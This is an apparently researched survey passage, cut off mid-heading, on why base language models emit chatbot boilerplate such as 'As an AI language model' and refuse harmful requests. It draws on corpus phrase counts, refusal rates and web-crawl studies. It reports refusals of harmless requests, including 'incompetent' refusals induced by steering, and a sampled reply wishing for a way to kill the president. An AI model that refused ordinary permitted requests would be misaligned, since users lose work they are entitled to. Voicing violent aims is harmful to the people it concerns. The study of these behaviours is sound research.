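Samples from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, look very different. A forum user gave it questions that researchers ask finished assistants to check for signs of harmful goals. The questions were innocent, such as how to make a quick buck. The prompts either used the special markers of a chat template or imitated a program that sends a question to a named chatbot and prints the answer.

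The answers were fluent and would have been hard to distinguish from a real assistant's. For the prompt about making a quick buck, the model listed suggestions under bold headings, including freelance work and online surveys, and ended with a reminder to watch out for scams. When the prompt in the imitation program offered GPT-4o mini one wish, the model wrote a reply wishing for world peace. When the prompt was addressed to Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, the reply included the standard assistant boilerplate "I'm an AI language model, so I don't have personal wishes".

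The user picked each published example from about two to ten candidates, mostly to leave out odd formatting, and described the rest as similar. There were about 30 responses in all. In one of the unselected responses, the assistant wished for a way to kill the president. The user also had to add a note to the imitation program explaining that the model was being asked to make a wish, because without it the model often confused the roles and had the chatbot apologize for being unable to grant wishes. These samples show that the model can write such text, but not how often it does.

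The large model's outputs may not contradict Šekrst's result, because every prompt announced a chatbot, and two of the three published examples named one. The closest match in her experiment is the story framing, which is also where OLMo 2 1B spoke as an AI most often. The large model is clearly better at the imitation. Nobody knows whether it would also call itself an AI after a plain "Q:" and "A:", since the user didn't try her framings. Even if it did, size would be only one possible reason, because the two models also differ in their training data.

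In the view of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real and fictional AI systems, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a base model would produce chatbot text whenever the prompt makes a chatbot the likely speaker, and different prompts could produce different chatbots.

In a second informal experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, another forum user gave the model a single sentence announcing a conversation between a human and GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5, and generated 50 continuations for each name at a temperature of 1. In one continuation, GPT-5 greeted the user with "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". In another, supposedly recorded in 2017, GPT-5 answered yes when asked if it was conscious. In a third, Grok-5 cowered before a domineering user. Many continuations were incoherent, and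 some were stories about AI or extracts from papers rather than conversations.

A language model summarized the continuations and flagged some for a closer look, and the user then published the most striking examples of nine recurring themes. This selection favors unusual conversations, so it probably underrepresents standard boilerplate. Counting the formula in all 150 original continuations would show how common it was, but the user didn't do this.

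### Base models that claim to be ChatGPT

The clearest report of a base model claiming to come from OpenAI is about the base version of Llama 3 8B. Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, built a public demonstration in which people could chat with base models. Sample exchanges in the prompt showed each model how to answer, so it needed no further training. Lin noticed that Llama 3 8B "often thinks it is built by OpenAI", though he didn't say how often.

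The sample exchanges gave the model the role of an assistant, but the name OpenAI probably came from its training data. The same base model had produced an arithmetic question from an empty prompt, with no hint of a chatbot. Its claims to come from OpenAI therefore confirm that a model's most likely text can leave out something the model has learned quite well.

The name could have come from ordinary web pages or from a dataset that Meta chose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs.

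The evidence for Mistral is indirect. In *Trained with chatgpt outputs*, a discussion on Hugging Face's website, a user complained that a version of Zephyr, an assistant built partly by Hugging Face, seemed to have been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A Hugging Face staff member thought the problem lay more with the Mistral base model, because the makers of the tuning data had aggressively filtered out references to OpenAI and other assistants built on Mistral had the same problem. This inference is reasonable, but it would be stronger if someone had tested the base model itself. Zephyr's developers had also used a modified version of the filtered data, and the staff member believed only that it was still mostly free of such references.

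*who do llms self identify as* studied finished assistants more systematically, asking 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 8% of the answers gave a name other than the model's own, most often ChatGPT or Claude. About 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once, but the errors were concentrated in some of them, and the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese questions the most.

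According to the experimenter, ChatGPT was almost the only AI assistant in the training data soon after its release, so nearly any model trained to be an assistant came to output claims that OpenAI had made it, and these claims became more varied as later data described more assistants. The other common explanation is that developers train their models on a competitor's outputs. The results give no separate rate for base checkpoints, so the 8% is not an estimate for base models, and it is unclear how much of the confusion existed before post-training.

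There seem to be no published figures on how often base models claim to be ChatGPT or add moral disclaimers to ordinary text. The reminder about scams from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is a mild example of a disclaimer, but it came in an assistant's reply. An unprompted moral warning at the end of a recipe or a crime story would be much better evidence that assistant behavior had spread beyond the chatbot role.

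## Comparison with GPT-3 davinci, LLaMA 1 and Pythia

ChatGPT's release created a natural experiment, since researchers can compare base models from before and after it without training any themselves. The older models also refuse, but they hardly ever use a chatbot's stock phrases. However, researchers have tested only a few of these older models, and only lightly.

The training data for GPT-3, LLaMA 1 and Pythia largely predates even the test versions of InstructGPT. Meta released LLaMA 1 in February 2023, but 82% of its training data came from web crawls of 2017 to 2020, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024). Kissane and colleagues consider the other parts, such as GitHub code and books, unlikely to contain refusals in ChatGPT's style. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a collection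 of web pages, books, papers and code that it had published by the start of 2021. GPT-3 came out in 2020.

### Short refusals from LLaMA 1

*Base LLMs refuse too* found that LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, mostly in short, blunt terms, while its chat version, Vicuna 7B, refused with long moral explanations.

Vicuna's developers made it by training LLaMA 1 on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, so comparing the two models roughly isolates the effect of ChatGPT's text. LLaMA 1 could already refuse, but the long moral explanations appeared only in Vicuna. Some of Vicuna's extra politeness may come from its prompt, which described a polite assistant, while LLaMA 1's prompt did not.

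LLaMA 1 also produced incompetent refusals. Kissane and colleagues describe these mainly in an experiment where they added the model's own refusal direction to its activations, which made it refuse even harmless requests incompetently. One of them later remarked in the comments on how frequently LLaMA 1 refuses incompetently, which suggests that it also does so without this intervention. They published no count, so it is unclear how many of the about 50 ordinary refusals were incompetent.

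General confusion can't explain all of LLaMA 1's refusals of harmful requests. The three base models in the experiment refused 3% of harmless requests on average, so even if the other two refused none, LLaMA 1 refused at most about 10%. It therefore refused harmful requests at least five times as often as harmless ones.

Kissane and colleagues are also cautious about drawing conclusions from the blunt wording of LLaMA 1's refusals. They thought the model's replies often seemed rather dumb, and some only repeated the request. A weak model might write short refusals because it can't sustain a long explanation, whether or not its training data included ChatGPT's explanations.

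### Pythia 12B and the polite assistant

A reader of the post doubted that the three models were pure base models and suggested trying Pythia, whose training data is public. One of the authors then tested Pythia 12B with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. If he used the same 100 requests as before, the 95% interval for that rate is about 6% to 20%, well below the half that LLaMA 1 refused.

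Vicuna's two-sentence introduction raised this rate to 100%. It describes a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and it doesn't mention danger, rules or refusing.

Pythia may have predicted refusals because assistants do turn down harmful instructions. But a number of the refusals were incompetent, so the introduction may only have made Pythia more likely to say "I'm sorry, I don't know" instead of rambling when it couldn't answer. Telling these explanations apart would require Pythia's refusal rate on harmless requests with the same introduction, which the author didn't report. If that rate were also near 100%, the refusals would not be specific to harmful instructions.

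If he used greedy decoding again, that may also have exaggerated the change. The labels also changed, from "User:" to "USER:", but that probably matters less than the introduction.

The reader who had proposed Pythia was puzzled because a search of the Pile found no examples of the refusal Pythia had given, and the Pile's filtering didn't seem to explain it either. The result is less strange than it sounds because language models routinely write sentences that aren't in their training data, and a refusal needs only an apology and a mention of the request, both of which are common in ordinary English.

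A two-sentence introduction raised the refusal rate of a model with no ChatGPT text in its training data to a level as high as any measured in newer base models. A high refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a newer model learned from a chatbot. It could also result from a prompt that suggests a polite assistant, or from the model already associating the label "Assistant:" with one.

### First-person AI statements from Pythia 410M

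The best evidence on whether older models state that they are AIs comes from Pythia 410M, a much smaller member of the same family. Šekrst tested it with the same ten questions and five framings as OLMo 2 1B. It produced 42,500 continuations over 34 checkpoints, and only 62 (0.15%) contained a first-person statement of being an AI. She read all 62 and judged them accidental, because the "I" did not refer to the model in any of them. Pythia usually wrote as a human, such as a speaker discussing meditation or somebody answering a reporter.

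Pythia produced only six strings of the "as an AI" family, all from the quotation framing. The full phrase "as an AI language model" doesn't occur in the Pile, so Pythia probably assembled these shorter strings from ordinary words.

OLMo 2's rate was 1.9%, but this isn't quite comparable with Pythia's overall rate, because 12 of Pythia's 34 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it had learned very little. Those checkpoints produced 15,000 of its continuations. Even if all 62 statements came from the remaining 27,500, Pythia's rate would be only 0.23%. Leaving out OLMo 2's two least trained checkpoints, which produced no such statements, raises its rate to 2.0%, about nine times Pythia's.

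Pythia produced roughly 125 continuations that referred to an AI in the third person for every first-person statement, compared with about 15 for OLMo 2. Stories and articles about AI were common long before ChatGPT, so a model could learn from them to describe a talking machine without often writing as one.

Size could account for some of the difference, since OLMo 2 1B has more than twice as many parameters. The amount of training is a less likely reason, because OLMo 2 was already producing first-person AI statements after 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's full training run. The most plausible cause is the content of the training data. Šekrst notes that OLMo 2's corpus includes assistant transcripts, while the Pile predates their spread.

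Still, calling a statement "accidental" depends on interpreting its meaning, and most of OLMo 2's statements might also count as accidental, because 74% of them were a chatbot's lines in a story. The evidence for a difference in frequency is stronger than the evidence for any difference in what "I" meant in the two models' outputs.

### The missing rate for GPT-3 davinci

There seems to be no published refusal rate for the original GPT-3 davinci on harmful requests, and no count of its AI disclaimers. OpenAI withdrew the model in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer measure either. The few outputs in circulation are not enough to estimate them. OpenAI's moon-landing output, for example, is a single response that the company chose as an illustration, and it neither refuses nor complies.

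GPT-3 davinci is easy to confuse with later OpenAI models that have similar names. OpenAI gave text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 post-training, so their refusals are not evidence about base models. davinci-002 is a base model, but OpenAI released it in 2023 to replace the original davinci, so its refusal rate would not be the refusal rate of GPT-3.

A researcher's 2023 comparison shows how much models with similar names can differ. He gave OpenAI's models an empty prompt and looked at both their most likely text and random samples.

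| Model | Type | Text from an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Original base model | Mostly film reviews and lists of characters in films and games |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Early instruction-tuned model | Repeatedly, a high school in Los Angeles |
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned model | Mostly news-agency stories on US politics or Canadian sport |
| text-davinci-002 and -003 | Later post-trained models | A file of Java code for a "demo-service" |
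| code-davinci-002 and code-cushman-001 | Code models | Nearly the same Java file |

Four models with different names and purposes shared their most likely text, but davinci's was different. The researcher suspected that the four were fine-tuned on the same dataset, though a common base model could explain at least part of the overlap. Either way, results for text-davinci-003 can't be assumed to apply to davinci.

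Davinci's film reviews contain no sign of an assistant, as expected of a model from 2020. But text-davinci-003 wrote Java code even though OpenAI had trained it as an assistant, so the reviews are almost no evidence of whether davinci would have refused a request in a dialogue.

### What the next word after "As an AI" measures

A public list of chatbot clichés, compiled to help people clean datasets, describes a much quicker test that seems to separate old models from new ones. The test is to give a model the words "As an AI" and check the probability of each possible next word. The list's maintainers report that the probability of "language" is close to 100% with Llama 2 and Mistral but almost 0% with LLaMA 1. They take this as proof that the newer models learned from datasets generated by OpenAI's GPT models.

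LLaMA 1 is a good control, because its result shows that "language" isn't just what ordinary English would put there. What the test can't show is how often a model produces the formula. The probability of a reply to a prompt *x* that starts with "As an AI language" has two factors:

P("As an AI language" | x) = P("As an AI" | x) · P("language" | x, "As an AI")

The experimenter supplies the first three words, "As an AI", so the test doesn't measure how often a model begins a reply that way, and it only approximates how often the model would then complete the phrase. A model that begins 1 in 10,000 replies with "As an AI" and then continues with "language" 99% of the time would pass the test almost perfectly, but it would use the phrase in only about 1 in 10,000 replies.

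The test also doesn't measure how much chatbot text a model has seen. If a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that begin with "As an AI" and 950 of them continue with "language", a model that learns this well will give the word a probability of about 95%, whether the corpus has a billion tokens or a trillion. A few forum threads full of pasted ChatGPT answers might be enough to produce a high probability. Šekrst similarly says of her own test, which uses a longer version of the phrase, that a high probability for "feelings" would show only that the phrase had become an established unit.

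The results for Mistral and LLaMA 1 suggest that a model's ability to complete the formula is separate from its tendency to refuse. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the parts of a model that produce refusals, found that the base version of Mistral 7B, which completes the formula almost perfectly, refused 16% of requests from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions. LLaMA 1, which apparently hasn't learned the formula, refused about half of the requests in JailbreakBench. The two sets of requests differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

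### The puzzle of Llama 2's cutoff

The maintainers' explanation fits Llama 2 poorly. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023) gives September 2022 as the cutoff for the pretraining data, two months before ChatGPT's release. If both the cutoff and the reported probability are right, Llama 2 can't have learned the formula from ChatGPT.

The maintainers may have tested the chat version. According to the same card, some of the tuning data for the chat models is from as late as July 2023, so a chat version could easily have learned the formula. The maintainers call the models "foundational", which suggests base versions, but they don't specify which checkpoints they used.

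The stated cutoff could also be inexact. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that the effective cutoff of a model's knowledge often differs drastically from the one its developer states. New web crawls contain many old pages, which would make the effective cutoff earlier and the boilerplate harder to explain. An inexact cutoff would explain the boilerplate only if the training data included text from after November 2022. That is possible, since Meta released Llama 2 only in July 2023 and, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* points out, the precise composition of its data is unknown.

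A third possibility is that the phrase came from text about or by earlier models, which would require neither an error nor ChatGPT. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, journalists and bloggers began writing about "AI language models", and any of them could have written a sentence such as "As an AI language model, GPT-3 has no beliefs". OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models may also have contributed some examples. LLaMA 1's crawls end in 2020 and would have missed most of this text, while Llama 2's data could include nearly two more years of it. However, such sentences were probably not common enough to push the probability close to 100%, because "As an AI" also begins many sentences about AI researchers and AI companies.

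Rerunning the test on the base version would rule out the first explanation. Letting the model write a few more words would help distinguish between the others, because "model, I don't have personal opinions" would suggest a chatbot source and "model, GPT-3 has" would suggest an article.

Until somebody does this, it's unclear which group Llama 2 belongs in, and that weakens an otherwise quite informative comparison. When Qi and colleagues forced base models to start their replies to harmful instructions with just "I apologize", the share of harmful replies fell to 14.4% for Llama 2 and 14.1% for Gemma, whose data runs into 2023. The similar results suggest that a model doesn't need to have seen ChatGPT's text to continue an apology without helping, but only if Llama 2 hadn't seen any.

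### What else changed besides the date

Refusal rates alone don't separate the older models from the newer ones. Yu and colleagues measured rates of 16% for Mistral 7B, 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 48% for Llama 3 8B, all roughly between Pythia 12B's rate and LLaMA 1's. Of the three newer models that Peng and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.5 9B is clearly outside that range.

Meta's models come closest to a comparison within one company. LLaMA 1 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B all refused about half of the harmful requests, and the rate did not rise after ChatGPT's release. But each model faced a different set of requests, so the similar rates could be a coincidence.

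The number of parameters doesn't explain the pattern, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia refused much less than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 1. Ability is a more plausible explanation, because Meta trained LLaMA 1 7B on about three times as many tokens as EleutherAI used for Pythia 12B, and Pythia's nonsense replies lowered its refusal rate.

A model's ability probably affects its wording as well, but it doesn't seem to be the only factor. Qwen 1.5 0.5B has one twenty-fourth as many parameters as Pythia 12B, yet many of its refusals read like a chat assistant's. That style seems more likely to come from its training data than from its size.

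The wrapper is harder to rule out as an explanation, because its effect on Pythia was larger than almost any difference between models. If Qwen's training data included its chat template, the template could make it answer like an assistant, much as Vicuna's introduction did for Pythia. LLaMA 1's prompt had only bare labels. Testing every model with both wrappers, on harmless as well as harmful requests, would show how much of the difference in style remains when the wrapper is the same.

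Safety filtering and instruction data also became more common over the same period. To isolate the effect of the crawl date, one could train the same model twice with the same filters and no instruction data, once on crawls that end before November 2022 and once on later crawls.

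## How often the phrases occur in training corpora

When a base model's training data is public, researchers can search it for a chatbot's stock phrases instead of inferring their presence from the model's outputs. In text collected up to early 2023, "as an AI language model" was extremely rare. It was about 9,000 times as frequent in the dialogues used to train OLMo 2 as an assistant. Later web text contains far more chatbot writing, but nobody seems to have published a count of the phrase in it.

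### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. For the six-word corpus "to be or not to be", the list looks like this:

| Place in the list | Starting word | Text from there to the end |
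|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6th | be |
| 2 | 2nd | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4th | not to be |
| 4 | 3rd | or not to be |
| 5 | 5th | to be |
| 6 | 1st | to be or not to be |

The texts that begin with "to be" form one block, at places 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. To find the ends of the block, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats this on the remaining half. This narrows a list of 2.6 trillion positions to one in about 42 steps. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

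The index is large, at 7 bytes per token. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed version 44% the size of the text, but counting a phrase with it can take seconds.

Both tools find only exact matches, so Šekrst, who used the first to count assistant phrases, searched for each phrase with and without an initial capital and with both kinds of apostrophe, then added the counts. Her search for "as an AI language model" would still miss "as a language model, I". It would also count a newspaper article that quotes ChatGPT, since a match doesn't show who is speaking.

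### From zero to thousands per billion tokens

Šekrst searched two pretraining corpora, the Pile (383 billion tokens) and Dolma v1.7 (2,605 billion), and two datasets from OLMo 2's post-training. The instruction mixture has about 0.65 billion tokens. The preference mixture, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, has about 0.53 billion. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

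| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The Pile's smaller size doesn't explain its zero for the full formula. At Dolma's rate, it would contain about 109 examples.

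Some of the phrases point to a chatbot more clearly than others. In the Pile, "I don't have feelings" occurs about 900 times, probably because people write that they don't have feelings for somebody, and "I am an AI" occurs 95 times. A base model that produces either phrase could have learned it from human writing. "As an AI language model" and "I don't have personal opinions" are much better markers of chatbot text, because neither occurs in the Pile.

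The figures for the two post-training mixtures are less exact than those for the corpora because Šekrst estimated the mixtures' sizes by assuming four characters per token. Values between 3.6 and 4.4 would put the instruction mixture's rate for the formula between 2,398 and 2,931, still far above 0.28. The preference mixture's rate covers rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so it doesn't show that OLMo 2's developers wanted the model to answer with the formula.

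### How a small dataset can outweigh a large corpus

Rates can hide how few examples there are. Dolma contains the formula 742 times in 2.6 trillion tokens, and the instruction mixture contains it 1,737 times in 0.65 billion. If a developer added the mixture once to a corpus like Dolma, the total would be

742 + 1,737 = 2,479

or 3.3 times the original count. The mixture would supply 70% of the examples but only 1 in 4,000 tokens. About 280 million tokens of such dialogue would be enough to match everything in Dolma. For OLMo 2 itself this is hypothetical, because the mixture belongs to its post-training.

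The total count of a phrase is weak evidence of whether it came from web contamination or from data that a developer added on purpose. Most of the 2,479 matches came from one small dataset, but the count alone could suggest that the web was full of chatbot text. The location of the matches is more informative, because web contamination should be spread thinly over many sites, while an added dataset should produce a dense cluster in one part of the corpus. The index of Liu and colleagues can also retrieve the documents around a match, so anyone can check this on a corpus they have indexed.

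The phrase would be even more concentrated if the developer added the mixture late in training. In a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, the size that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, it would occur about 18 times per billion tokens, roughly 60 times as often as in Dolma.

The exact wording may also indicate which data a base model learned from. In Dolma, "as an AI language model" is more common than "as an AI, I", by 742 to 229, whereas in the instruction mixture "as an AI, I" is more common, by 4,458 to 1,737. A base model that learned mainly from this mixture should therefore often continue "As an AI" with a comma, while one that learned from Dolma should more often continue it with "language". But "as an AI language model" is also more common in the preference mixture, by 2,591 to 1,452, so the wording can help test whether a model learned from one particular dataset but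 can't distinguish web text from chosen data in general.

Šekrst had predicted that base models would learn the formula from web text written in the chatbot era. She concluded from the counts, and from the base model's results staying flat during training, that OLMo 2 learned it in post-training instead. If the formula were as frequent there as in Dolma, the 4 trillion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's main training stage would contain it only about 1,100 times. That may be enough for a model to recognize the phrase, but it is unlikely to make the model use it in ordinary answers.

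Her conclusion is convincing for this model, but it can't simply be extended to base models with newer web data, because the last web crawl in Dolma took place only about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes crawls from the fifth week of 2020 to the sixth week of 2023.

Dolma v1.7 is also only an approximation of OLMo 2's data, as Šekrst acknowledges. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report, states that 3.71 trillion of the roughly 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens came from a different web corpus, DCLM-Baseline. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.28. Xu and colleagues have indexed DCLM-Baseline, so a search could provide an actual count.

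### The rise after the spring of 2023

The best-known evidence that chatbot text spread through web crawls comes from Hugging Face's 2024 work on FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus built from 96 crawls by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Small test models performed better when trained on the latest crawls, and the team wondered whether text written by language models was the reason.

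No method reliably detects AI-generated text, so Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report tracks seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until crawl 2023-14, about four months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. Dolma's crawls ended just before this rise, so its rate of 0.28 probably understates the formula's frequency in later crawls.

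The frequency of the seven expressions is only a proxy for the amount of chatbot text. People also write "delve" and "dive into", and many of ChatGPT's answers contain none of the expressions. Hugging Face acknowledges both problems and relies on the change over time, because the frequency should have stayed about the same if the amount of chatbot text had not changed. A change in how people write could also raise the frequency, but is unlikely to explain such a sudden increase.

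The proxy is even weaker evidence about assistant boilerplate, because it combines seven expressions and only one of them identifies the writer as a language model. Suppose "as a large language model" occurs once in a sample and the other six expressions occur 10,000 times. If that phrase became 100 times as frequent, the total would rise by only about 1%. The increase therefore shows that ChatGPT's style spread, but not that its disclaimers or refusals did.

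The team also concluded that the newer text did not seem to drastically harm its test models and might even help them. So a developer who judges data by benchmark scores would have little reason to remove it.

### AI-written pages in 2026

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The study examined 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls by Common Crawl, starting in January 2019, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

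The study scored the pages with two automatic detectors, which sometimes flag human writing as AI text and sometimes miss AI text. It corrected for false alarms using crawls from before 2022, when very few pages could have contained AI text, and for misses using texts of known origin. The resulting 95% interval is 22.9% to 24.4%, but it depends on the detectors' errors following the pattern that the statistical model assumes.

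The share of AI-written pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards at these rates gives about 11% in January 2025 and 2% in February 2023, when Dolma's last crawl took place. The share in a base model's web data could therefore be about twelve times as large if the data comes from 2026 rather than early 2023.

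The share of AI text in a corpus also depends on which pages the developer collects. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Pages on the most linked-to sites had a share of 11.6%, compared with 27.5% on the least linked-to ones.

Visokay and colleagues mention a study by Graphite, which found that the share of AI text among newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. This is consistent with their own result because a crawl contains pages of all ages. Its share of AI text can keep rising as recent pages accumulate, even if the share among new pages has stopped growing.

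These estimates cover all AI-written text, and most of it is probably ordinary articles, product descriptions and advertising. People who publish a chatbot's answer have a reason to delete "As an AI language model", and they have little reason to publish a refusal. Rare oversights could still add up. If a quarter of pages contain AI text, 1 in 10,000 of those pages still contains the phrase, and the average page has 1,000 tokens, the phrase would occur 25 times per billion tokens. That is almost 90 times as often as in Dolma but less than a hundredth as often as in OLMo 2's instruction mixture.

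The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, but a search could replace it with a measurement. Xu and colleagues offer a public search tool for three crawls from January to March 2025. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that FineWeb now extends to crawls from June 2025. That would let Hugging Face extend its phrase measurement by a year or more, preferably with a separate curve for each phrase.

### What quality filters keep

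A page from Common Crawl enters a training corpus only if it passes the developer's filters. Some websites trap crawlers in an endless maze of machine-written nonsense pages, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept only 3.0% of the captured pages. This is an extreme case, and fluent chatbot prose should pass much more often. Some filters may even favor it.

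*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the filter behind DCLM-Baseline, a simple classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers for training assistants. The rest were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier uses single words and pairs of words to give higher scores to pages that resemble the good examples. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's web data is the top-scoring 10% of the pages.

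A filter of this kind changes the share of chatbot pages as follows:

share after = share before × (pass rate of chatbot pages / pass rate of all pages)

If a filter keeps 10% of all pages and half of the chatbot pages, the chatbot pages' share of the corpus rises fivefold. It could rise at most tenfold, if every chatbot page passed. In a corpus with Dolma's rate, a tenfold rise would increase the formula's frequency from 0.28 to about 2.8 per billion tokens. Several filters in a row could have a larger effect, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the rate at about 1% of the instruction mixture's. Crawls from before 2023 also contain little ChatGPT text for any filter to keep.

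Nobody seems to have directly measured how often chatbot pages pass, but style appears to affect the scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier with the same training setup may have learned to treat news articles, and other text not written as questions and answers, as low quality. Such a classifier would tend to discard journalism about chatbots while keeping pages on which a chatbot answers a question.

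Filters that select for educational value may have a similar bias. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had a chat model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, grade 460,000 pages, then trained a classifier to predict the grades. Filtering with this classifier removed 92% of the corpus. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier. Such a classifier would probably give a high score to a chatbot's tidy explanation of photosynthesis but not to a bare refusal, which explains nothing. These filters could therefore increase the share of chatbot prose in a corpus while reducing the number of refusals.

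*Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 documents containing benchmark questions in a large web corpus and recorded how highly different quality classifiers ranked them. Repeating the experiment with pasted chatbot answers and refusals would show how strongly each classifier favors such text.

Ordinary cleaning rules are unlikely to remove much assistant boilerplate. Ettinger and colleagues deleted stock phrases from the web pages for Olmo 3, but the examples they give are phrases like "items in cart" and "read more...". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed any line that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. At Dolma's rate, and with pages as long as those in OLMo 2's web data, a batch would contain "As an AI language model" only about 11 times. Most of those sentences would continue differently, so few lines would repeat often enough to be removed.

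A developer could filter out the text deliberately, but might discard a lot of other text with it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested how text about AI affects a model's behavior, used a keyword filter meant to catch most references to AI systems and nearly all negative portrayals of AI. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data. The filter produced many false positives because it was designed to miss as little as possible, so these figures are not estimates of how much chatbot text the data contained. The paper considers the method unsuitable for commercial training runs. A filter for the exact phrase "As an AI language model" would discard far less, but it would miss every refusal worded differently.

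### Corpora that outsiders cannot search

All of these counts come from open corpora. The base models that prompted the debate, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, have no public training corpora to index. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their choice of pretraining data as a trade secret, even when they release the model. Šekrst did not extend her study to Qwen or Llama, because that would require examining each family's own corpora and training stages.

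Llama 3's pretraining data extends to the end of 2023, so it probably includes pages from the first months of the rise that Hugging Face measured. Meta also used Llama 2 to help build its quality filters. The public crawls of 2023 can therefore show what chatbot text was available to Meta, but not how much of it the filters kept or how many assistant dialogues came from other sources.

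## What developers say they put into pretraining

For most of the base models that refuse, the only evidence of what went into pretraining is the developer's account. Several developers disclose that they added instruction data, used text written by other models or removed unsafe text. None of the developers discussed here mentions adding refusals, but only DeepSeek and Arcee AI describe their data in a way that seems to rule it out, and Arcee does so for only one unusual checkpoint. The fact that the other developers don't mention refusals is weak evidence that they added none, because they write these accounts mainly to explain how they achieved good benchmark scores, and refusals don't help with that.

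### Instruction data in Qwen

According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining so that the model would follow instructions better, and used Qwen models to write some of the other pretraining text. Both kinds of data could teach a base model to write like an assistant. The report doesn't give the amount of either, and its description of the pretraining data doesn't mention safety filtering or refusals. The only safety examples it mentions are in the set of more than 500,000 examples that the team used later to make the chat versions.

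The team also notes that it included instruction data in previous Qwen models. These probably include Qwen 1.5, the generation before Qwen2 and the one Kissane and colleagues tested. Training on instruction data would explain why the Qwen 1.5 base model worked so well with an unmodified chat template. But instruction data need not contain refusals. A "multi-task" collection could consist entirely of translation, summaries and arithmetic.

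The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names two chat models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a version specialized in math, that generated synthetic data for pretraining, particularly on math, code and general knowledge. Chat models have little reason to refuse in these subjects, so a base model trained on this data would more likely pick up a helpful tone than refusals.

A chat model sometimes declines a writing task, though. If it is asked for a billion pages and declines one in every 100,000, the data will contain 10,000 refusals unless the developer removes them. The corpus would normally include the model's output but not the instruction that led to it, so a base model could learn the wording of refusals from these pages, but not much about which requests to refuse.

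The Qwen team is least clear about Qwen3.5-9B-Base, released in February 2026, which refused nearly every harmful request that Peng and colleagues gave it. On the model card, Qwen calls the checkpoint "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". That entry may be left over from the chat model's card, though Qwen lists only "Pretraining" for another base checkpoint, Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base.

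According to the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the team also trained the special markers that open and close a chat turn, so that users could fine-tune the model efficiently with the official chat template. A model normally learns to use such markers from text that contains them, so the training data probably included some formatted dialogues. A user asked Qwen on the model's discussion page whether the checkpoint had received instruction tuning, safety alignment or similar training, but apparently got no answer. It is therefore especially unclear how this model, which has the highest measured refusal rate among the base models, was trained.

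### Filtering and distillation in Gemma and Ministral

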